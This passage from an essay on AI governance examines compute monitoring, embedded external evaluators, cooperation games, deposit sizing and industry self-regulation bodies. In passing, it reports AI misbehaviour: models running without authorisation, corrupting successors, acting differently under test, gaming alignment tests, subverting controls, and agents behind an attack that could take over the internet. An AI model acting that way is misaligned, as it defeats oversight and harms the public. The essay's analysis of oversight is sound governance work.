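Still, shame depends on other people watching, unlike the conscience that Hardin dismissed in 1968. If nobody can check a developer's promise, breaking it causes little embarrassment. The Hutterite comparison is also imperfect because companies do not feel shame. Their executives and researchers can, but a frontier developer employs far more than 150 people, most of whom never meet their counterparts at a rival.

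### What a compute meter can and cannot show

Compute is one of the easier things to watch. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that four properties make it a practical target for regulation:

- Others can detect it, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
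- Suppliers can exclude a user by refusing to sell or rent chips.
- Inspectors can count the chips and measure how much work they can do.
- Few companies supply it. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines needed to print them.

Garrido-Merchán likewise observes that only a few firms and states have the clusters needed to train frontier models. Hardin's herdsmen could count one another's cattle, but no supplier could limit their herds by refusing to sell them more.

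But a meter shows only how much compute a developer uses, and the same chips can train a more capable model, test an existing one or answer customers' questions. An agreement to limit the total number of chips would be fairly easy to check, but it would restrict safety research along with everything else. It would also become less restrictive over time, since better methods let developers get more from the same chips. An agreement to spend a fifth of compute on safety would support safety research more directly but be much harder to check. A company could relabel ordinary work as safety work, much as the users in an earlier example ran busy-loops to meet their target.

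Researchers have also proposed ways to check the purpose. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of its training run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to see whether the results matched the snapshots. A chip working on an undeclared model would hold weights that inspectors could not reproduce from the record.

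Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If 5% of the chips were working on a hidden training run, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The harder problem is getting trustworthy snapshots from chips that the developer controls without exposing its trade secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to verification. They rely on security features inside chips, on separate devices attached to the chips, or on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. According to the paper, nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies. For now, the methods that rely on people are the most readily available.

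### The model a company submits and the model it uses

Safety testing has its own visibility problem. Outside evaluators have usually received a model's final version shortly before release. By then, the developer's staff may have spent months using earlier versions that had access to internal systems and different safeguards. A developer could truthfully report that the submitted model passed every test while using a riskier one to write its software.

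Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons to start external testing earlier. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, warns that a misaligned model could start running without authorisation inside the company or try to corrupt its successor before any release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

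The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 are an attempt to close this gap. They are outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that their job is to check whether the company follows its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. He compares them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and calls their presence the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

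In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their conclusions.

Three weeks later, METR published two assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version of Anthropic's August report gave readers less information and sounded more certain than the private version, although the numbers barely differed. According to Brinsa's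 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version called it plausible that the true figure was above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

METR's review came out 16 weeks after 15 July, well within the nine-month limit in the example. However, METR was judging an uncertain threshold rather than catching a company that had broken an agreement.

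Rivals still saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and it means that, unlike the users in the model, developers cannot see one another directly and have to trust an intermediary.

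METR may be well placed for this role because it also takes part in OpenAI's pilot programme, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. An evaluator that works inside two rival companies could tell each whether the other was keeping a promise, without revealing how the other's models work. It could do this only if both companies gave it enough access.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, with access limited to an agreed scope. They will look for signs during training, testing and internal use that models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on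 them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether the safeguards would detect this. The restriction came to light quickly because Apollo had secured the right to describe the limits on its work publicly.

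Short visits also leave gaps. If evaluators came for four months each year, a breach that began the day they left could continue for eight months before they returned. With six-week visits, it could continue for ten and a half months, which is too long in the example with six users. Permanent access, which Anthropic has promised, avoids this problem.

Developers that can see one another may still disagree about how to interpret what they see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. Evaluators could therefore have complete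 access and still disagree about whether a company had broken its promise. An agreement that ends at the first accusation would be especially fragile under these conditions. A promise not to train a certain model before a certain date would be easier to judge than a promise to train it safely.

### A prize that ends the game

The threat of future losses deters a company only if the competition may last long enough for it to suffer them. The weight *w* is therefore the company's patience multiplied by the chance that the competition will continue. If a company values next year's earnings at 90% of this year's but sees a one-in-three chance that somebody will win the race for good before then, its weight is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. If it thinks the chance is one in two, its weight is 0.45, and six developers would have to detect a breach within six months instead of nine.

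Faster progress has a similar effect. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If a cheat's gains depend on how far it advances, not how many months pass, doubling the speed halves the time available, from about nine months to less than five. METR's 16 weeks would still be fast enough, with little time to spare.

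A decisive prize also makes cheating more attractive. Suppose a year of cheating gives one of the six users a 10% chance of winning something worth 10,000, which adds 1,000 to the gain of 306. The weight needed for cooperation then rises from 0.67 to 0.90. A company that sees even a one-in-ten chance that the race will soon be over can reach a weight of 0.9 only if it is otherwise perfectly patient.

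This objection is serious, but it assumes that the winner could keep and control what it had built. Amodei writes that in six to twelve months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those behind the Hugging Face attack could be capable of taking over the entire internet. A company that expected its own models to do this would see less to gain from winning. Developers who believe they can control such a system are therefore harder to restrain than those who doubt it, even if they have no better grounds for their belief.

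### Outsiders whom nobody is watching

The model also assumes that all users join the agreement, but some may refuse. In the earlier example of six users with *A* = 84 and *b* = 1, suppose the members choose the total use that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

| Members of the agreement | Outsiders | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
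| 6 | 0 | 294 | None |
| 5 | 1 | 157 | 784 |
| 4 | 2 | 110 | 441 |
| 0 | 6 | None | 144 |

When members limit their use, outsiders use more. With one outsider, the five members therefore do only slightly better than if nobody cooperated, and the outsider earns five times as much as each member. With two outsiders, the members would be better off with no agreement.

In a group as small as six, each member is harder to do without, so a company that refuses to join can demand a great deal for its cooperation. Olson noticed the same about companies in a market, where an agreement may need everyone to take part and each holdout can bargain for most of the benefit.

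Embedded evaluators can't evaluate a company that won't admit them. Some developers have not signed the White House Accord, and others are in countries where American evaluators have no access. Amodei proposes to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but acknowledges that checking compliance would be hard. He also insists that such governments must not build powerful AI first, so he would not accept an agreement that imposed a long slowdown only on companies in democracies.

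Compute is more useful here because a new developer needs chips, and suppliers and cloud companies can see a large order even if the customer has promised nothing. But a group that watches only large orders may miss a developer that needs less compute because it has found a more efficient method or copied one from a rival.

### Unequal members

Frontier developers differ in size, and an agreement that ignored this would probably satisfy none of them. Suppose the six users divide their 42 units according to present size. A member with 30% of the units earns 529 a year by cooperating and 745 by cheating, while a member with 10% earns 176 and 534, respectively. If the agreement collapsed and all six could expand equally, each would again earn 144.

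The larger member will cooperate at any weight above 0.36, while the smaller one needs 0.92. If both have a yearly weight of 0.6, the others can take two years to detect a breach by the larger member but only two months to detect one by the smaller member. A member with less than about 8% would earn less than 144 and would prefer no agreement.

A small developer that could not obtain more chips would gain less from cheating than these figures suggest. But leading developers will tend to favour limits based on current size, because these preserve their lead, and developers further behind will find such limits hardest to accept. The leaders could offer the others a larger share, or pay for their safety testing, in return for earlier and closer inspection.

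## Whether a contract is a form of coercion

Suppose five developers make an agreement of this kind, pooling some of their chips and sharing a held-out test set. A meter records what each member uses. Each member leaves a deposit, which it forfeits if it breaks the rules, and the others can expel it for a serious breach. No government wrote these terms or made anyone sign them.

The five solved the problem by themselves, by agreeing to penalties that bind them all. If the agreement works, it is a counterexample to the strong reading of Hardin, that only an outside authority can preserve a commons. But it is an instance of his remedy on the weak reading, that some penalty is necessary but anyone may enforce it.

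### What Hardin's wording supports

Critics have mostly attacked the strong reading. Garrido-Merchán takes Hardin's lesson to be that only privatisation or "external coercion" can prevent collapse. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) describes the same belief among policy analysts who agreed with Hardin.

The 1968 essay is less definite about who does the coercing. Hardin wrote only that the arrangements that produce responsibility create "coercion of some sort". One of his examples is a city's parking meters. The city council is an outside authority to each driver but not to the drivers as a group, because they elect it and it answers to them. Hardin complained that officials in Leominster, Massachusetts, had covered the meters with plastic bags one Christmas and offered free parking, and he suspected that this won them votes.

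A private car park with the same prices and fines as metered parking would give drivers the same reason to leave on time, but through a contract. If a meter is coercive because it makes a long stay expensive, so is the car park. However, a contract coerces only people who have agreed to it. A driver can refuse the car park's terms by going elsewhere, whereas the law against bank robbery applies to robbers who never accepted it.

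The weak reading is easier to defend, but no evidence could count against it if "penalty" includes an angry look or the fear of losing a partner, since every successful group then has penalties. The reading is testable only if "penalty" means something narrower, such as a fine, a charge or an exclusion that somebody has the power to impose. It then predicts that a group whose members can only talk to one another will fail.

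### Groups that could talk, fine one another, or both

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested the assumption that people facing a strong temptation cannot make credible promises without an outside enforcer. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the design and results.

Eight players each received either 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could invest each token in a shared resource, where the return fell as the group invested more, or elsewhere for a fixed return. The group did best with 36 tokens in the resource. In theory, selfish players will invest 8 each, or 64 in total, and earn 39% of the best possible result. The earlier formula for selfish users, 4*n*/(*n* + 1)², also gives about 39% when *n* is 8, because the game has the same structure as the model behind that formula.

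With 25 tokens each, the players achieved the following shares of the best possible result.

| What the players could do | Share achieved | Share after the cost of fining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | No fines |
| Talk once | 55% | No fines |
| Talk before every round | 73% | No fines |
| Fine one another but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then use fines that the experimenters had set up | 85% | 67% |
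| Talk, then vote to adopt fines of their own | 93% | 90% |

Ostrom's 1998 account gives lower figures for some of these games, such as 62% for talking before every round, but the order is the same.

A player paid a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player, who lost between 10 and 80 cents. Players fined one another too much, even though a selfish player should never pay to punish someone when everyone shares the benefit. They mostly punished heavy users, but Ostrom reports that some players who had been fined seem to have taken "blind revenge" on light users, whom they suspected of fining them. When players could not talk, the fees and fines exceeded the extra earnings.

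The last row counts against the strong reading. These players chose their own limits, set their own fines and decided whom to punish, and only 4% of their decisions broke the agreement. However, the experimenters deducted the fines from the players' earnings, so nobody could refuse to pay. A group of companies would need a court, or an agent holding their deposits, to collect fines from members who refused. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that rules must come from outside, but not the claim that a group needs outside help to collect from an unwilling member.

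The row's data also come from few groups. Six had the chance to adopt fines, and four did. The other two achieved 56% of the best result and broke their plans 42% of the time. Since the groups chose for themselves, more cooperative groups may have been more likely to choose fines.

The weak reading is hard to reconcile with the results of the 10-token version. Groups that talked before every round achieved 99% of the best possible result, up from 34% without talk, although players could not fine one another. Players took more than they had agreed in only 19 of 368 decisions, or 5%. They did scold one another, but they could see only that somebody had cheated, not who. One player complained that "some scumbucket" was investing too much. A defender of the weak reading could call the scolding coercion, but only by using the loose definition that makes the claim impossible to test.

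Discussion did more than inform the players. Ostrom describes an experiment by Moir in which the experimenter told players which joint strategy would earn the most, and this changed their behaviour for only one round. Ostrom concludes that discussion works largely because people reach an agreement, come to trust one another and can criticise those who break the agreement.

Two other experiments suggest that penalties may add little once people can talk. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* found that letting players punish one another did not increase cooperation, whether or not they could also make informal agreements. The agreements worked significantly better. In a later experiment by Janssen and colleagues, groups harvested tokens from a shared resource under different combinations of rules. *Reason* magazine estimated from the results that average harvests would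 be 530 tokens with neither talk nor punishment, 882 with talk alone and 902 with both. Adding punishment to talk therefore raises the estimated harvest by about 2%, assuming that each rule would have worked equally well over a full set of sessions.

But talk was less effective in the 25-token game, where players had more to gain by cheating. Even when they could talk before every round, they broke their agreements 13% of the time and left about a quarter of the possible benefit unearned. The weak reading does not always hold, but it remains plausible where the temptation to cheat is strong, which is the case that matters most for AI developers.

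### Players who vote to bind themselves

A group can use penalties only if people agree to be subject to them, and each person would rather leave that to the others. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied this problem with groups of four. Each player had 20 points per round. Each point put into a common fund returned 0.4 points to each of the four players, so the contributor lost 0.6 points and the group as a whole gained 0.6.

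Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join a body whose members had to put in all their points. The body formed only if every willing player then voted for it, and its members shared a running cost of 2 points. Players who stayed out could contribute any amount. If outsiders contribute nothing, the earnings are as follows.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
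|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | None |

If three players form the body without the fourth, each earns 23.3, compared with 20 if no body forms. If players care only about their own earnings, the most stable outcome is a body of three with one free rider. But players usually voted such a body down. They formed a body of any size in 43% of rounds, and 83% of those bodies included all four players. In a second version, where each point contributed paid every player 0.65, the figures were 61% and 68%. Groups formed bodies more often with practice, and by the final rounds at least 70% of groups had one. Contributions were higher and steadier than in groups that could not form one.

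Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the votes against partial bodies to a dislike of unfairness. Players preferred losing money to supporting someone who paid nothing. If developers think the same way, one company's refusal to join could prevent an agreement that would have benefited the others even without that company.

The experiment counts against the strong reading, because players accepted an obligation nobody forced on them. It is less informative about enforcement, because the rules of the main sessions prevented members from cheating. In additional sessions, members could cheat but lost more than they gained by it. The results were similar, although players took longer to learn.

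### When the harm falls on someone else

In both experiments, players who restrained themselves protected their own group's earnings. But much of the harm from a carelessly tested AI model would fall on people outside the industry. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), designed a game closer to that situation, in which the present group gains nothing by holding back. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for another group of five. If they take more, all later groups get nothing.

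When players decided individually, 68% of them took a fair share of 10 or less. Yet only four of the 18 pools that should have passed to a second group refilled, and no group after the third found anything left. In another version, every player proposed an amount and all five received the median proposal. All 20 pools in that version survived until the game ended.

A short calculation shows why the vote made such a difference. Suppose fair players take exactly 10 and the rest take 20. When players decide individually, one greedy player pushes the total over 50, so all five must be fair. If each player has a 68% chance of being fair, the chance that all five are is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. Under the median rule, three fair players are enough, which raises the chance of staying within 50 to 81%. The vote also reassured people that others would not undo their restraint, and the share of fair proposals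 rose to 88%, which brings the chance to nearly 99%.

The rule had to cover everyone to protect the pools. Hauser and colleagues also ran a version in which the vote bound only three of the five players, and far fewer pools survived. When they simulated longer games by resampling the players' choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations if the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5% if it bound three.

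These results fit the weak reading well. Most people held back voluntarily, and a minority ruined the pool until a rule stopped them. Hauser and colleagues did not test whether talk alone would have been enough. But *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) let players in a similar game punish members of their own generation, with only partial success. Players have less reason to punish when the victims are outside their own group.

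The median rule also differs from a fine because it made taking too much impossible. The operator of a compute pool can do the same by having the scheduler refuse jobs above a member's limit, and a tester can refuse to score a twenty-first submission. Testing models thoroughly requires a developer to act, which neither kind of refusal can force, so the agreement needs a penalty for developers that don't do it.

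### How far the players resemble companies

The players in Ostrom's experiments earned $15 to $25 in an hour or so, and those in Kosfeld's earned about €24. Even with stakes this small, the results can refute a universal claim such as "users never govern themselves", because a few counterexamples are enough. They can't show how often companies would succeed.

Some of the differences suggest that companies would do worse. When the players' endowment rose from 10 tokens to 25, cheating rose from 5% to 13%, and a frontier developer can gain far more than a few dollars by cheating. The players also made their promises face to face and acted on them minutes later, whereas the executive who signs an agreement may have left by the time another executive decides whether to break it. Developers also don't know exactly how their choices affect everyone's earnings, as the players did.

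Inequality may be less of an obstacle. In a similar experiment by Hackett, Schlager and Walker, some players had three times as many tokens as others, and the groups still came close to the best result when they could talk. Companies also have lawyers, written records, and years of dealings with one another in which they can build or lose trust.

Ostrom reports higher-stakes evidence from Nepal, where Lam compared 150 irrigation systems, some governed by farmers and others by a national agency. After allowing for differences such as size and terrain, Lam found that the farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more crops, even though the farmers built with mud, trees and stones and the agency used modern engineering. Farmers who organise may differ from those who do not in ways Lam could not measure, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the strong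 reading. They fit the weak reading well, because the farmers appoint monitors and punish people who break the rules.

### One agreement, built on Ostrom's principles

The specific rules of long-lasting commons varied too much to generalize from, so Ostrom's eight design principles describe broader features. Systems that survive tend to have most of these features, fragile systems have some, and failed systems have very few.

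The five developers' agreement could apply the principles to a pool of 50,000 chips and a set of 10,000 questions kept by an independent tester.

| Principle | Clause in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The contract lists the members, the chips and the questions, and treats a company and its subsidiaries as one member |
| Benefits in proportion to costs, and rules that suit local conditions | A member's chip-hours and test submissions depend on the chips and new questions it supplies, and limits on chips apply only when the pool is full |
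| A say in changing the rules | Any member may propose a change, and four of the five must approve it |
| Monitors who answer to the users | The members jointly hire an auditor, who reads the chip meter and the tester's log |
| Graduated penalties | A late payment brings a warning, repeated overuse costs part of the deposit, and leaking questions costs all of it and leads to expulsion |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | A standing arbitrator rules within 14 days |
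| Official respect for the right to organise | The members get confirmation from competition authorities that they may run the pool |
| Several layers of organisation | Engineers manage the daily queue, a board sets the shares, and a public regulator handles dangers to outsiders |

The members' right to change the rules matters for compliance as well as fairness. According to Ostrom, people who think a system burdens them more than it benefits them, and who cannot propose changes, may start to cheat whenever they can. Others then copy them. Garrido-Merchán considers the right to change the rules the principle that most clearly separates a commons from a company, where owners set the rules, and from a regulator, which applies rules set by law.

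Under graduated penalties, the first penalty is mild and deters little. According to Ostrom, it mainly shows everyone that monitors notice cheating, without treating every lapse as a crime. This works for herders who occasionally graze one animal too many, but it would not work for a company that needs to break a rule only once, by copying the entire test set. The agreement should therefore base penalties on the seriousness of each breach, not only on the number of breaches.

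The requirement that officials respect the group's rules weakens any claim that the group manages without the state. Farmers in Nepal have long had the authority to form water associations and enforce their own rules. Ostrom accepts that few resources in modern economies are entirely free of government rules, and she counts a system as self-governed if its users make many of the rules, though not necessarily all.

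### How large a deposit must be

Suppose a member could gain *G* by breaking a rule, for example by training its next model on the test questions, and the other members would detect and prove the breach with probability *p*. If caught, the member keeps its gain but loses its deposit, *D*, and its membership, which it values at *V*. Its expected loss is *p*(*D* + *V*), which exceeds the gain if *D* is greater than *G*/*p* − *V*.

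If *G* is $30 million, *p* is 0.6 and *V* is $10 million, then *G*/*p* is $50 million and the deposit must exceed $40 million. At exactly $40 million, the expected loss is 0.6 × $50 million, or $30 million, which equals *G*, so the member has no financial reason to prefer honesty.

| What changes in the example | The deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $40 million |
| The chance of proving a breach rises to 90% | $23 million |
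| The chance of proving a breach falls to 30% | $90 million |
| Membership is worth nothing to the member | $50 million |
| Membership is worth $50 million to the member | No deposit needed |
| A member that is caught must also hand back its gain | $10 million |

Losing membership is the same kind of penalty that sustains cooperation when users meet repeatedly. The deposit adds to that penalty when the loss of membership is too small or too distant to deter a member. Better monitoring or a duty to return the gains from a breach can replace part of the deposit, though a company can't return what its engineers have learned.

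An arbitrator's mistakes make deposits less attractive. If the arbitrator has a 2% chance of convicting an honest member, cheating raises the chance of punishment by only 58 percentage points, and the deposit must exceed about $42 million. An honest member also expects to lose about $1 million through error, so the pool must be worth at least that much to that member.

Frontier developers could afford such sums, since $40 million is about one day of Anthropic's rent to SpaceX. But the required deposit grows with the gain from a breach. If a company could gain $10 billion by breaching, the deposit would have to exceed $16.6 billion, which is more than a year of that rent. A deposit can therefore protect a test set or a queue, but it can hardly deter a company that believes it is about to gain a permanent lead.

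### Where a contract falls short

A contract relies on courts, and therefore on the state, even if no official ever reads it. The members can reduce this reliance by placing deposits with a neutral agent in advance, so that a member accused of cheating has to sue to get its money back. That member may win, because American courts can refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is unreasonably large compared with the harm, and the formula above bases the forfeit on the cheat's gain and the chance of proof, not on the other members' losses. If a breach cost them only $5 million, a judge might regard a $40 million forfeit as an unlawful penalty.

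This partly supports the strong reading. The developers can write their own rules, watch one another and choose the penalties, but their power to collect those penalties ultimately comes from a public authority. Hardin would presumably have accepted this arrangement, since it has an enforcer and the consent of those it binds. Unlike in the usual picture of outside control, the state enforces terms it did not write.

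Vague terms are another difficulty because they make breaches harder to prove, and *p* in the formula is the chance that a breach is both noticed and proved. Suppose the other members notice 80% of breaches. If the rule allows 20 test submissions a month, members might use the tester's log to prove 95% of the breaches they notice. That makes *p* 0.76, and the deposit must exceed $29 million. If the rule calls for "adequate testing" and members can convince the arbitrator of only a quarter of the breaches they notice, *p* is 0.2 and the deposit must exceed $140 million.

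The members could replace "adequate" with requirements they can count, such as a list of tests, a set number of hours of expert work and four weeks of access before release. These are much easier to enforce, but a developer could satisfy all of them and still test badly, for instance by giving the experts a version of the model that it does not plan to release.

Expulsion does little to a member with plenty of its own compute, because its *V* is close to zero, as in the $50 million row of the table. Ostrom observed the same problem in fisheries, where local fishermen need the stock to last, while industrial fleets can exhaust it and move on. Expelling a large member may also hurt the others more than it hurts that member. If one company supplies 40% of the chips, the remaining four lose that capacity when it leaves, so they will be tempted to forgive it, and the company knows this. They could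 require every member to leave its chips in the pool for six months after an expulsion, but a company with that much bargaining power might refuse to sign.

Members may also forgive breaches that harm only the public. If all five find thorough testing expensive, they can quietly agree not to enforce it, and outsiders usually have no right to sue over a contract they did not sign. A majority of the players in Hauser's game could likewise have voted to empty the pool. They did not, but their restraint cost them only part of a small payment.

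Enforcement is even less certain across borders. Most countries have signed the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce arbitration awards made abroad, but a court may refuse if an award conflicts with its country's public policy. A deposit held in a neutral country avoids the need to collect money from a foreign company, but it does not give an auditor access to that company's data centre. A government that did not sign the contract can order the company to keep the auditor out.

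## Industry bodies that police their own members

Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators and stockbrokers have each tried to enforce rules on their own industry through a self-regulatory body, which the industry's firms run. The three bodies differ mainly in what a member loses by breaking the rules. AI developers are now building similar bodies but have not yet settled what members who break the rules will lose.

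### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of one American company, Union Carbide, but public distrust spread to the whole industry. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. They reported their own progress, and for more than a decade the association did not require outside inspections or set explicit penalties for falling short.

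Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the releases of listed toxic chemicals that US plants must report to a public federal register. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and measured how far each company was above or below that level. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

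The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and relatively heavy polluters, so they may have differed from the rest in ways the figures don't capture. But heavy polluters usually have more cheap improvements left to make, which should have helped members improve faster. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that plants whose owners took part released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants.

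For accidents, the same two economists found the opposite, estimating that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. This is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. A company that bears much of the loss has reason to follow good advice even if nobody punishes it for ignoring it.

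A programme without penalties may also attract companies with poor records, because they gain the most from sharing a badge with careful ones. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found signs of this where members had little reason to fear expulsion. In the 2000s the chemical association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require independent certification.

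### Nuclear operators and INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the country's nuclear utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. The federal Price–Anderson Act makes them share part of the loss by requiring every reactor owner in the country to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's liability insurance.

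An operator can hold this belief and still be careless. Suppose skimping on maintenance saves an operator $3 million but raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that operator $200 million and the other operators $400 million in total. The operator's own expected loss rises by only $2 million, so it skimps. The others' expected loss rises by $4 million, so they would gain by spending anything less than that to stop it. Companies therefore have a reason to police one another when an accident at one would hurt them all, and INPO gave them a way to do so.

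Roughly every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes staff from other utilities, who watch the plant's employees at work and know what good work looks like. INPO then grades the plant. The grades aren't public, but INPO's president reveals them to the assembled chief executives, so those with badly graded plants have to face their peers.

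Embarrassment was not always enough to change how a plant was run. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had a much greater effect once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

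Insurance adds to the pressure on operators, which INPO itself can't fine or shut down. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require a reactor's owner to carry property insurance, so an operator that INPO expelled might struggle to keep its licence.

The average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and every American operator belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. INPO and the regulator both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

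Nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI developers lack. Most were regional monopolies at the time, so they lost no customers by teaching each other how to run a plant. Anthropic, by contrast, removed evidence from METR's published assessment because it might have helped competitors.

### Stockbrokers and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that polices more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines firms, licenses the people who work for them and punishes misconduct. In 2021, it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation.

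Federal law backs these fines by forbidding most brokers to deal with the public unless they belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA had no authority to sue an expelled firm for an unpaid fine. FINRA can still collect from firms that want to stay in business, because it can suspend those that don't pay. It can also bar individuals from the industry, and an employer can't take on that penalty for them, as it could a fine.

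FINRA is subject to a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq market, and the NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. Two years earlier, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz had noticed that these dealers almost never quoted many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide.

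Even a body with compulsory membership and the power to put a member out of business protected its members at their customers' expense. Correcting this required outside economists and a regulator with authority over the body.

### What membership has to be worth

| Body | Harshest penalty | Why the penalty matters to a member |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in its first decade | Disapproval from other members | The member cares about the industry's reputation |
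| INPO | A bad grade or the loss of membership | Peers see the grade, the insurer requires membership, and a regulator can close the plant |
| FINRA | Expulsion, or a bar on individuals | The law makes membership a condition of doing business |

The deposit formula from the five developers' agreement helps explain the differences. Without deposits, the value of membership, *V*, must exceed *G*/*p*, where *G* is the gain from a breach and *p* is the chance that the body proves the breach and expels the member. In the earlier example, *p* was 60% and *V* had to exceed $50 million. If the body hardly ever expels anyone and *p* falls to 1%, *V* must exceed $3 billion.

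Responsible Care was weak because expulsion was unlikely and a chemical company could stay in business without membership. The value of membership, *V*, is high for FINRA because a broker's membership is worth as much as its whole business. INPO falls between the two because much of the value of its membership comes from the insurer and the regulator.

The number of members explains less than Olson would have predicted. FINRA, with thousands of firms, had less trouble than the chemical association, with fewer than 200 members, because the law more than offset FINRA's size. Having few members helps most where they have to notice and punish breaches themselves, as INPO's members partly do.

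The loss of a deposit could hardly deter a developer that stood to gain $10 billion from a breach, but the threat of losing the right to stay in business might. However, an industry body might hesitate to expel a company that millions of people and many government offices rely on, and *p* would then fall towards zero. FINRA usually fines its biggest members and rarely expels them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

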